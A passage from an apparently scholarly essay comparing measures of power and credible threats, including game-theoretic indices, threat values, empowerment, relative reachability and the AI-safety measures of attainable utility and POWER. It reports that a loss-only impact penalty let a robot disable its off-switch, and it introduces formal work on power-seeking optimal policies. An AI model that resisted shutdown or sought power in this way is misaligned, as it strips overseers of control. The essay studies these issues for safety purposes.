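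*Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) argues that researchers should not choose which possible preferences to consider. It instead varies each player's attitudes from wanting only to help someone to wanting only to hurt them. A player's power over another is the difference between the other's payoffs when the player takes each of these extremes, divided by the difference when everyone, including the other player, takes them. The landowner would get 2 if the council wanted only to help them, because it would never sue, and 1 if it wanted only to hurt them, because it would always sue and the landowner would comply. If the landowner also wanted to keep their own payoff down, they would put up the fence, lose the lawsuit and get 0. The council's power over the landowner is therefore (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2. This calculation doesn't use the council's actual preferences, so the result is the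 same whether its threat is credible or empty. Without a right to sue, the council's power is 0.

### Whether power depends on what its holder wants

Some theorists think a measure of a player's power should ignore that player's own preferences. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued in 2005 that power is an ability to affect outcomes, and that having an ability is different from using it or wanting to use it. As Schmidtchen and Steunenberg quote them, "being disinclined to do something does not imply the inability to do it". Braham and Holler conclude that a player's power lies only in the strategies the game form makes available. The council can sue whether its threat is credible or empty, so on their view it has the same power in both versions.

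Schmidtchen and Steunenberg ask why anyone should care about an ability it would never be rational to use. They also give an example in which the players' available strategies alone are a poor guide to who does well. Three legislators vote in turn on a pay raise that needs two votes. Each gets 2 if the raise passes without their support, 1 if it passes with it, 0 if it fails without it and −1 if it fails with it. The first legislator votes against, knowing that the other two will then vote in favor because the raise would otherwise fail. Each of the three would be decisive if the other two split, so the standard voting indices give them equal power, but the first gets 2 and the others get 1.

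Napel and Widgrén give the reply most relevant to threats in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005). They argue that what a player can bring about depends on what the others do, which depends partly on what they expect that player to do. Those expectations depend on the player's known or suspected preferences, so its power does too. They give the example of the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, whose oil money could buy more or less abroad depending on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and machine parts.

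Napel and Widgrén also question whether one can separate what people cannot do from what they do not want to do. Braham and Holler would remove "arrive by elevator" from the options of someone with a phobia of elevators, but not from those of someone who strongly prefers the stairs. Yet a strong dislike can shade into a phobia. Napel and Widgrén quote the philosopher David Hume, who was unarmed when an enemy with a sword passed him, but did not think himself in the enemy's power, because fear of the magistrate restrained the enemy as well as chains would. The magistrate does nothing in this example, but his unplayed response still removes the enemy's power.

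Whether the council's preferences affect its power in the footpath game depends on which of its abilities counts as power. Braham and Holler are right that the council can sue whether or not it wants to. But only the landowner can keep the path open, and they do so only if they expect a lawsuit. Dahl defines power by what the other party does, so by his definition the council's preferences affect its power whenever the landowner knows or guesses them. Napel and Widgrén accept that preferences matter less where they hardly affect how others behave, as in a general election.

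### Menus of outcomes

One way to keep the idea of ability without ignoring preferences is to hold everyone else's preferences fixed and vary only the player's own. According to Görlach and Motz, Ulysse Lojkine proposed in 2022 to collect every equilibrium outcome that could arise as one player's preferences varied, and to measure that player's power by the size of the set. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, develop a version for rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome. If φ is the rule, *R*ᵢ is what person *i* reports and *R*₋ᵢ is what the others report, then person *i*'s menu is

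*M*ᵢ(*R*₋ᵢ) = {φ(*R*ᵢ, *R*₋ᵢ) for every possible *R*ᵢ}.

In a yes-or-no vote, a voter whose vote decides the result has the menu {yes, no}, while any other voter's menu has only one outcome. The approach can also separate a person's freedom to choose for themselves from their power over others. Suppose three people take turns picking from three objects, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the second and third people both like *a* best and *c* least. The first person can pick any object, so their own menu has three items. The second person gets *b* if the first picks *a*, and gets *a* otherwise, so the first person's menu for the second has two items.

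Basteck and Lojkine find that two attractive goals for an assignment rule conflict when there are at least four people and as many objects. The first goal is that each person can, for some preferences of the others, choose freely among all the objects. The second is that nobody can ever move another person between more than two objects. No rule can meet both goals if it is also efficient and no group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

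They restrict their results to strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. This excludes a rule that asks the landowner and the council in the footpath game for their preferences and then carries out the subgame-perfect outcome. In the empty version, an honest council would get 0, but it could get 3 by pretending to prefer a lawsuit to an undisturbed fence, because the rule would then have the landowner comply.

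If we use menus anyway, the council's menu has two outcomes in both the credible and the empty version. The landowner would comply if the council preferred suing to yielding, and the fence would stand if the council preferred yielding. A lawsuit is not on the menu, because a landowner who expects one complies. In the no-response version, the council has no right to sue, so its menu has one outcome, in which the fence stands.

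Under a strategy-proof rule, people always get the item they like best on their own menu, but the council in the empty version gets the fence even though compliance is on its menu and would give it 3. To get compliance, it would need different preferences, or would have to make the landowner think it had them. Its menu therefore lists outcomes that councils with different preferences would get, and this council can't simply choose among them.

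Credibility does change the landowner's menu. The landowner can have an open path or a lawsuit in the credible version, and an open path or an undisturbed fence in the empty and no-response versions. Both menus have two items, so counting them would miss that the credible threat replaces the landowner's favorite item with the worst one. Basteck and Lojkine hope to see the approach extended to games in which other players adapt to a change in one player's strategy, as the landowner does here.

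### The value of a threat in a bargain

All these measures assume that the council and the landowner cannot make a deal. In 1953 Nash studied players who can sign binding agreements. In his model, each player first declares what it will do if talks fail. They then choose the actions that are best for them jointly and share the gains. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe the case in which payoffs are like money and players can pay each other.

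Let *s* be the highest total payoff the players can reach together, and let π₁ and π₂ be what they would get if they carried out their threats. Each player receives this payoff plus half of what they gain by agreeing, so player 1 gets

π₁ + ½(*s* − π₁ − π₂) = ½*s* + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference π₁ − π₂ affects the split. Player 1 therefore chooses a threat to maximize it, and player 2 chooses one to minimize it. If δ is the resulting difference, player 1's threat value is ½*s* + ½δ and player 2's is ½*s* − ½δ. Lloyd Shapley found this formula, and Adam and Ehud Kalai later discovered it independently.

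In the footpath game, *s* is 4, the total when the path stays open. Let the council be player 1. If the landowner complies, the council is ahead by 2. If the landowner puts up the fence and the council doesn't sue, the council is behind by 2. If it does sue, it is ahead by 1 in the credible version and behind by 1 in the empty version. The landowner's best threat is therefore to put up the fence, and the council's best threat, if it has the right, is to sue.

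| Version | If talks fail (landowner, council) | δ | Landowner's threat value | Council's threat value | Council pays landowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | lawsuit (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty | lawsuit (0, −1) | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No-response | fence stands (2, 0) | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The path stays open in all three versions because that gives the two players the most value combined. The threats determine only how much the council pays. The council pays 0.5 less when it has the right to sue than when it doesn't, even though it would never want to sue.

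An empty threat has this value because the players bind themselves to their threats before they negotiate. If talks fail, they can't reconsider, so it doesn't matter whether the council would then want to sue. The same applies to the landowner's threats. In the credible version without side payments, the council gets 3, but it gets only 2.5 once the landowner can commit to putting up the fence regardless.

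A threat still has to hurt the other player more than it hurts the player making it. In the empty version, suing lowers the council's payoff by 1 and the landowner's by 2, compared with letting the fence stand. If suing lowered the council's payoff by 3, the threat would be worthless, and the council's threat value would be 1, as if it had no right to sue. An older method, based on Shapley's early work, uses only what each player could guarantee itself, so it would give the council 1.5 in either case. The approach that Nash began and John Harsanyi extended to more than two players counts the threatener's own losses. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which one player could reduce its own payoff from 3 to 0 to reduce the other's from 3 to 1. The older method gives that player 4 of the total of 6, and the newer one gives each player 3.

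The extension to larger groups also covers officials who could demand bribes. Suppose a regulator can approve or block a large number of projects, all at once, and gets nothing directly from either decision. Kohlberg and Neyman calculate that the regulator's position is worth about a quarter of the projects' total value. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth about 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth a twelfth, because applicants can turn from one to the other. They also find that if a single regulator expects a punishment for blocking equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output, the regulator's share of a quarter is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². With *c* at one half, it falls to about 6%.

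Under this approach, a player never gains by losing an option. Kalai and Kalai use this property as one of their axioms for two-player games. It is consistent with Schelling's argument that players can gain by restricting their own options, because the threat value already assumes that every player can do so. Removing an option therefore gives no further advantage.

Threat values are lower in the empty version than in the credible one because the lawsuit costs the council more, not because the threat lacks credibility. The next table shows how each approach scores the council as the council's payoff from suing changes.

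| Council's payoff from suing | Strategic power index | Görlach and Motz | Size of menu | Threat value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (credible version) | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 2.05 |
| −0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 1.95 |
| −1 (empty version) | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Council cannot sue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Between the second and third rows, the council goes from slightly preferring a lawsuit to slightly preferring to yield. If the players cannot make binding deals, the landowner switches from complying to putting up a fence, and only Görlach and Motz's measure reflects this change. The threat value falls by just 0.1, which would be misleading in that setting. The threat value is the better guide if the players can make binding deals, because the path then stays open in both cases and the council's payment to the landowner rises only from 0.95 to 1.05.

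## What do empowerment and option counts register?

Most of the measures in the previous section require knowing what the players want. AI researchers often try to avoid this, because a robot's designer seldom knows the goals of the people around the robot, and one robot may have to do many tasks. They instead measure how much of the future an agent can affect. The simplest measures count the agent's options. The best-known formula, empowerment, gives the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later states.

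### Counting options

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) takes an example from the board game Othello. Strategy improved sharply when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, because a player with more moves does better on average. But a count of moves is flawed as a general measure, since different actions can lead to the same result and the same action can lead to different results.

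One can count the situations an agent can reach instead of its moves. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies π of E[γ^*N*],

where a policy is the AI counterpart of a strategy, *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* under that policy, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to *y*. Adding up the reachability of several states gives an option count that allows for chance.

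Krakovna and colleagues wanted to stop robots from doing needless damage. Their penalty compares the state *s* after the robot's action with the state *s*′ that would have followed if it had done nothing, and averages the loss of reachability over all states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over *y* of max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

A robot that breaks a hundred vases loses access to more states than one that breaks a single vase, so it receives a larger penalty. An older penalty, based only on whether the robot could return to one particular state, was the same in both cases.

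In another of their examples, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while a robot crosses the restaurant. If the penalty compares each state with the starting state, the robot has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer's meal can't be undone. The robot has no such reason if the penalty instead compares each state with what would have happened without the robot, since the customer would have eaten anyway. In this calculation, the customer is part of the environment, like the belt.

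In the footpath game, we can likewise fix the landowner's equilibrium policy and count the endings the council can reach from the start. In the credible version, the landowner complies, so the council can reach only the open path. In the empty version, the landowner puts up a fence, and the council can reach two endings, one by suing and one by yielding. In the no-response version, the council can reach only the undisturbed fence. The council therefore has the most options in the empty version, where its payoff is 0, and only one in the credible version, where its payoff is 3.

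### Influence in bits

Klyubin and colleagues borrowed their formula from the theory of communication, in which a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver reads what comes out, possibly garbled. They treat the agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor readings as the signal received. The more someone could work out about the actions from the readings, the more influence the agent has over what it observes.

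The calculation starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about something, written *H*. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. If *A* is the agent's action and *S* is the later reading, the mutual information between them is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once we know the action. Suppose an agent flips a light switch to "on" half the time, and the lamp always follows the switch. The lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit, and no uncertainty remains once we know the switch's position, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp is broken, it is 0.

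But mutual information is also 0 if the switch works and the agent always leaves it on, because then the lamp never changes. Empowerment avoids this by taking the maximum over every probability distribution *p*(*a*) that the agent could use to choose its actions:

Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*).

Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel. A working switch gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment even if the agent never touches it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, give the similar example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment therefore depends on the actions an agent could take, including those it doesn't take.

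Salge and colleagues show that if every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so it is an option count on a logarithmic scale. In a 10 × 10 maze, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. These sequences can end in at most 100 squares, so the agent's empowerment is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. When results are uncertain, actions add less to empowerment if the agent can't reliably tell them apart by their results.

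The result can depend on what the agent observes and on whether it fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance or can adapt along the way. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if the agent feels its hands move, but not if it observes only which page is showing. Much of the literature, including *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), assumes a fixed sequence of actions. That assumption makes no difference in the footpath game, where each player moves at most once, but what the players observe does. A council that could observe only whether a fence had gone up would have no empowerment in any version, so the calculations below assume that both players observe which of the three endings occurs.

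### The council's empowerment

When other agents are present, the calculation has to include what they will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does this for a person and a robot. It holds the robot's policy fixed and averages over its actions, which leaves a channel from the person's actions to the future. We can calculate the council's empowerment in the same way, with the landowner in the robot's place.

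In the credible version, the landowner complies and the path stays open whether the council plans to sue or to yield, so the council's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In the empty version, the landowner puts up a fence and the council chooses between two endings, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the no-response version, its empowerment is again 0 bits. Empowerment wrongly ranks the empty version above the credible one, and it gives a council that gets its way through a threat the same score as a council with no right to sue.

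Suppose instead that the landowner puts up a fence with probability *d*, regardless of the version. If there is no fence, the ending contains no information about what the council would have done. Engineers call this an erasure channel because it sometimes delivers a blank instead of the signal. Let the council plan to sue with probability *p*, and let *h*(*p*) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The entropy of the ending is *h*(*d*) + *d* × *h*(*p*). Once we know the council's plan, only the fence is uncertain, so the remaining entropy is *h*(*d*). The mutual information is therefore *d* × *h*(*p*), which reaches its maximum of *d* bits at *p* = ½.

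This result is the same in the credible and empty versions because it does not depend on the council's payoffs. It also falls as landowners become more obedient. A council that deterred 99 out of 100 landowners would have an empowerment of 0.01 bits per landowner.

A third possibility is that the landowner expects the worst. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use this assumption in a goal-based measure of human power. Their robot models people as expecting the worst action the robot has not publicly ruled out, which gives it a reason to make commitments. A landowner with such expectations complies whenever the council has the right to sue.

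| How the landowner behaves | Credible | Empty | No-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicts the council's response | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Puts up a fence half the time | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Expects the worst possible response | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The council's empowerment is never higher in the credible version than in the empty one, so in every row it fails the test of whether a measure reflects that the council would make the response. Empowerment differs between these two versions and the one without a right to sue only when the landowner is random, so that is the only row where it passes the test of whether a measure reflects that the response exists.

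The threat doesn't change the landowner's empowerment either. The landowner's options lead to two distinguishable endings in every version, so that empowerment is always 1 bit.

We could instead measure the council's empowerment once a fence is up, when it is 1 bit in both the credible and the empty version. Salge and colleagues allow a separate value for each state and average these values, weighted by each state's probability. But in the credible version the probability of a fence is 0, so the state in which the council could act has no weight in the average. Giving that state more weight would require a reason for choosing it over all the other states that never occur.

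The difficulty arises because Salge and colleagues define empowerment's channel by intervention, which means we set the agent's action ourselves and see what follows. Setting the council's action after the landowner has moved can't change the landowner's move. The landowner complied because they expected the council to act in a certain way, and the intervention doesn't change that expectation. Napel and Widgrén's variant, in which one player acts differently while the others' actions stay the same, got the council's power backwards for the same reason.

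Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the council wants any of the endings it can bring about. In the empty version, the council has 1 bit of influence, but it can bring about only a lawsuit or an undisturbed fence, and it wants an open path. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one of them. Under one robot policy, the person can flip seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, but the robot blocks the goals themselves. Under the other, the robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. The person's empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy and about 3.7 bits under the second, so a robot that maximized empowerment would choose the first, under which the person can reach none of the goals.

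### A bond that lowers empowerment

These measures can more easily handle a threat that begins with a visible move. In the empty version with the bond from Schelling's argument, the council may deposit 2 before the landowner decides, and it forfeits the deposit if it lets a fence stand. The landowner complies after a deposit and puts up a fence otherwise. The council can therefore bring about an open path by depositing, or either a lawsuit or an undisturbed fence by not depositing. With three reachable endings, its empowerment at the start is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit without the bond.

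Here the extra empowerment reflects a real gain in power, because the deposit is an action and the landowner reacts to it. But once the council has deposited the bond, the landowner complies whatever the council does next, so the council's empowerment falls to 0. If the council declines to deposit, its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent designed to move toward states with high empowerment would therefore decline, and would get a payoff of at most 0 instead of 3.

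Relative reachability has a similar problem. Compared with doing nothing, depositing the bond makes a lawsuit and an undisturbed fence unreachable, so a robot that made the deposit for the council would be penalized for losing options. But the penalty would be the same if the robot had accidentally locked itself out of the courthouse.

### When others react to a policy

Most work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. This assumption is adequate for examples such as mazes and vases. It is also adequate for a council with a reputation if the state includes a record of past lawsuits, because the next landowner is then reacting to what the council has done. But a single landowner who has never seen the council act has no such record, so the landowner's choice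 depends on what the council would do, which is part of the council's policy rather than the state or its action.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that depend directly on the policy. Its main example is a self-driving car whose maker tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both, and careful driving looks better. But if the maker then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start cutting them off. Trips take longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

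In an ordinary model, the next state depends on the current state *s* and the action *a*. Bell and colleagues add the policy π as a third input, so the next state is *T*(*s*, *a*, π), and rewards can depend on π too. The transition and reward functions are defined even for actions that the policy never selects. Unlike in a game, other agents can react to the policy in any way, not only with a best reply, so the model can also describe an irrationally timid landowner.

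The formula for empowerment varies how the agent chooses its actions while keeping the channel fixed. That assumption fails if the landowner knows the probability *p* that the council would sue, because the channel then changes with *p*. When *p* is above one half, the landowner complies and the mutual information is 0. When *p* is below one half, the landowner puts up a fence and the mutual information is the binary entropy *h*(*p*), which approaches 1 bit as *p* approaches one half. The council's empowerment is then 1 bit in both the credible and the empty version, but to approach that value the council would have to keep *p* just below one half, where the landowner puts up the fence despite the threat.

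Bell and colleagues' main theorem shows which threats a common type of learner can keep. The learner estimates the reward from each action in each state and comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. If its estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that in every state the learner keeps returning to, it takes only actions that are best given that it follows that policy.

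Suppose the council is such a learner, and a new landowner who knows its policy arrives each year. Most landowners do what is best for them, but occasionally one puts up a fence by mistake. In the empty version, the council learns from these accidents that suing brings −1 and yielding brings 0, so it starts to yield. The landowners know this and put up fences on purpose, and the council's yearly payoff falls from nearly 3 to nearly 0. In the credible version, the council learns from the same accidents that suing is better, and most landowners keep complying. Such a learner therefore keeps a credible threat and loses an empty one, as subgame perfection predicts. If nobody ever put up a fence by mistake, the theorem would not apply to the state with a fence, and the council could keep its empty threat indefinitely.

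The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle in which a predictor fills one of two boxes only if it expects you to leave the other behind. In Bell and colleagues' version, taking the second box always adds 5 to your reward, and the first box adds 10 if you are known to leave the second. An agent that always leaves the second box therefore gets 10, while one that always takes it gets 5. The learner can settle only on taking it, because that looks better by 5 whatever the prediction was. The council in the empty version is in a similar position, since yielding is always better by 1 once the fence is up, but being known to yield leaves it 3 worse off.

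Later work has tried to build agents that do better. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) study environments where others respond to an agent's policy "rather than merely to its realized actions". Their agent calculates each policy's lowest expected reward under any of a set of hypotheses about the world, then chooses the policy for which this is highest. In Newcomb's problem it takes only the opaque box, which is the best policy. So far the program handles only simple problems with a single state.

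When this agent learns something that rules out part of what might have happened, it keeps the value of that part as a constant, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. A council that reasoned this way could plan to sue in the empty version, because a known plan to sue brings compliance, and it would still sue if a fence went up by mistake. Backward induction from the council's payoffs would then predict the wrong response, and a landowner who relied on that prediction would be sued.

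### What a player can force

Some older measures do respond to the existence of a threat without relying on any assumption about how the landowner behaves. They describe what a player, or a group of players acting together, can force. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let *C* be the group, *s*_C its joint strategy, *t* the strategies of everyone else, and *o* the outcome. The group can force a set of outcomes *X* if

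there is an *s*_C such that, for every *t*, *o*(*s*_C, *t*) is in *X*.

An effectivity function lists every set of outcomes that each group can force. A group can force a set if it has a strategy that guarantees an outcome in that set whatever the others do, and game theorists call this ability alpha power. The strategy includes responses to moves that nobody makes, and the definition doesn't hold anyone's policy fixed.

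If the council plans to sue, the game can only end in an open path or a lawsuit. The council can't force the landowner to comply, but it can rule out an undisturbed fence. If it plans to yield, it rules out a lawsuit. Without the right to sue, it can't rule out anything, because the landowner alone decides whether the game ends in an open path or an undisturbed fence. Alpha power therefore does reflect the council's ability to sue, even when the council never uses it.

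The landowner's loss shows up here too. In the no-response version, the landowner can guarantee an undisturbed fence. If the council has the right to sue, the landowner can only ensure that the outcome is either an undisturbed fence or a lawsuit, and the council chooses which. The landowner's empowerment was 1 bit in both cases.

The same analysis applies to coalitions. In Widgrén and Napel's vote, a proposal passes if A and at least one of B and C support it. A alone can force the proposal to fail. B alone can't force either result, because A and C can pass the proposal without B, and A can block it whatever B does. B and C together can force it to fail by both voting against it. That threat is credible only if they can bind themselves to vote as a bloc, but the list of results they can force together is the same either way.

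Alpha power also cannot distinguish the version of the footpath game with a credible threat from the one with an empty threat, because it uses only the game form, which is the same in both. Braham and Holler would accept this result, but the effectivity function alone is not enough to predict whether the path will stay open.

Describing the moves in more detail doesn't separate credible threats from empty ones. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, compare alpha powers with "actual powers", which list exactly the outcomes that each choice leaves open. In their example, two robots control a warehouse gate. Robot *a* can open it, close it or leave the decision to robot *b*. In one scenario, leaving it to *b* lets *b* decide, while in the other it closes the gate. Both scenarios have the same alpha powers, because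 *a* can force the gate open or closed in either. The actual powers differ, because *a* can leave both results open only in the first. In the footpath game, the council's actual powers are the two pairs above (an open path or a lawsuit, and an open path or an undisturbed fence). They are again the same in the credible and empty versions, because the definition doesn't use preferences.

Some measures based on a player's own options therefore register unplayed responses. Alpha power registers the council's because it measures what the council's plan would rule out no matter what the landowner did. Empowerment doesn't, since it measures what the council's actions could change after the landowner's behavior is settled. Neither measure depends on whether the council would carry out its plan if it had to.

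### Assistants and bystanders

Some researchers have proposed AI assistants that increase a person's empowerment, since an assistant could then help without knowing the person's goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how such an assistant affects other people nearby. The simulated worlds are 5 × 5 grids with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walk toward a goal square, and when one of them reaches a goal, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes that block the way, and it learns to help only the user.

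They trained two kinds of assistant. One maximized the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it. An assistant "disempowers" the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 randomly generated layouts for each set of abilities.

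| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two aims are statistically significant only in the last two rows. The assistant's aim could therefore make a large difference even when the layouts and abilities were the same. Some assistants pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, while one that maximizes empowerment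 already expects the bystander to move at random and so has less reason to stop them.

In these experiments the assistant acts on the bystander, for example by blocking or freezing it. A threat could not have worked, because the bystander follows a fixed program that finds the shortest route to the goal and doesn't learn to avoid the assistant. Yang and colleagues say they are not analyzing an equilibrium in which each agent responds to the others.

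If the bystander could learn, freezing might become a threat that the assistant seldom had to carry out. Suppose the bystander can stay put or approach the user, and the assistant would freeze them in place if they approached. Both actions would leave the bystander on the same square. With the assistant's policy held fixed, the bystander's empowerment would be 0 bits, compared with 1 bit if the assistant would let them pass. It would be 0 even if the bystander always stayed put and the assistant never froze anyone. Empowerment can therefore reflect a threat that is never carried out, and whether the threatener would carry it out, when we measure the threatened party's empowerment and the punishment would erase the difference between that party's actions. A lawsuit doesn't erase that difference, because it leaves the landowner with a different and worse ending than compliance would.

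Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment would not reflect even the threat to freeze. Their algorithm tries each of an agent's possible first moves many times, has all the other agents move at random, and records where the agent ends up. The bystander's estimated empowerment in a given position therefore depends on what the assistant can do but not on what it would do, so it would be the same whether the assistant always froze anyone who approached or never did.

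Yang and colleagues first tried to remedy this by training an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts in which a walker had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

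Under the joint objective, the assistant also counts the options the bystander loses. The objective doesn't settle how much weight each person should have, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do. It also has the same problem with threats. In the footpath game, with the landowner's equilibrium policy held fixed, the council and the landowner together have 1 bit in the credible version, 2 bits in the empty version and 1 bit in the no-response version. An assistant that maximized this sum would not distinguish between a landowner who complies for fear of a lawsuit and one who is free to put up a fence. If it could make lawsuits more expensive for the council, it would turn the credible version into the empty one. This would help the landowner, but the assistant would do it only because the council would gain a choice between two endings it doesn't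 want.

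## What do attainable utility and POWER register?

The council's empowerment includes its ability to choose between a lawsuit and an undisturbed fence, although the council wants neither. Attainable utility instead depends on a goal, represented by a reward function that assigns a number to each state. It is the highest expected reward an agent could get from its current state by pursuing that goal.

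If we use the council's actual payoffs as its goal and hold the landowner's equilibrium choice fixed, the council's attainable utility is 3 in the credible version and 0 in the other two. The landowner's is 1 in the credible version and 2 in the others. The threat affects these numbers, but so does luck, since the council would get 3 from the neighbor who prefers an open path even if it had no right to sue. Calculating them also requires knowing what both players want, so AI researchers usually calculate attainable utility for many goals at once.

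### A penalty for changing one's own abilities

A factory robot might break an expensive machine because its designers forgot to mention the machine in its instructions. Correcting the instructions afterwards would not repair the machine. To prevent such damage, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed reducing the robot's reward whenever an action changes how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. They hoped that a robot that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

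Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the robot could expect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best for that goal. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The robot then maximizes its ordinary reward *R* minus a scaled version of the penalty:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

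Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), the total the robot could achieve after doing nothing. The designers choose λ, and a higher value makes the robot more cautious.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the penalty in five small grid worlds. In one of them, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which the robot can't retrieve it. An ordinary learning robot pushed the crate, while a penalized one went around it. Five auxiliary goals were enough for the penalty to work, even though they were random and contained no information about crates. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said that a single auxiliary goal had been enough in later work with larger environments.

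With the best version of the penalty, the robot behaved well in all five worlds. Relative reachability, the earlier penalty based on which states a robot can reach, failed in two. Changing any one of the new penalty's main design choices made it fail in at least one world. For example, the new penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A version that penalized only losses let the robot disable its off-switch, because the robot loses no abilities by doing so.

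The timing of the comparison also matters. Suppose staying switched on is worth 1 per step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.996. If the robot can still disable the switch one step later, waiting changes its attainable utility by only 1, while permanent shutdown would reduce it by 250. The best version therefore compares what the robot could achieve after several further steps of doing nothing, when the shutdown has already happened.

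The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with the robot's starting state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli chose this baseline partly to allow for the reactions of people nearby. But it treats people and natural forces alike. In an example Turner discussed on AXRP, a robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot is penalized for saving it. Turner did not know of a clean solution.

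By then he was also less hopeful about using the method to control very capable AI. Even if it worked, competing companies would be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact than their rivals did. Researchers are still developing the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the attainable utilities with any scoring functions the designer chooses and adjusts λ while the system runs. This gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

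### Averaging over goals

When Turner wrote the first paper, he could not explain formally why random goals protected things that people care about. His attempt to find out led to POWER, which is attainable utility averaged over many possible goals. The definition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

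where *V*\*(*s*) is the attainable utility for reward function *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

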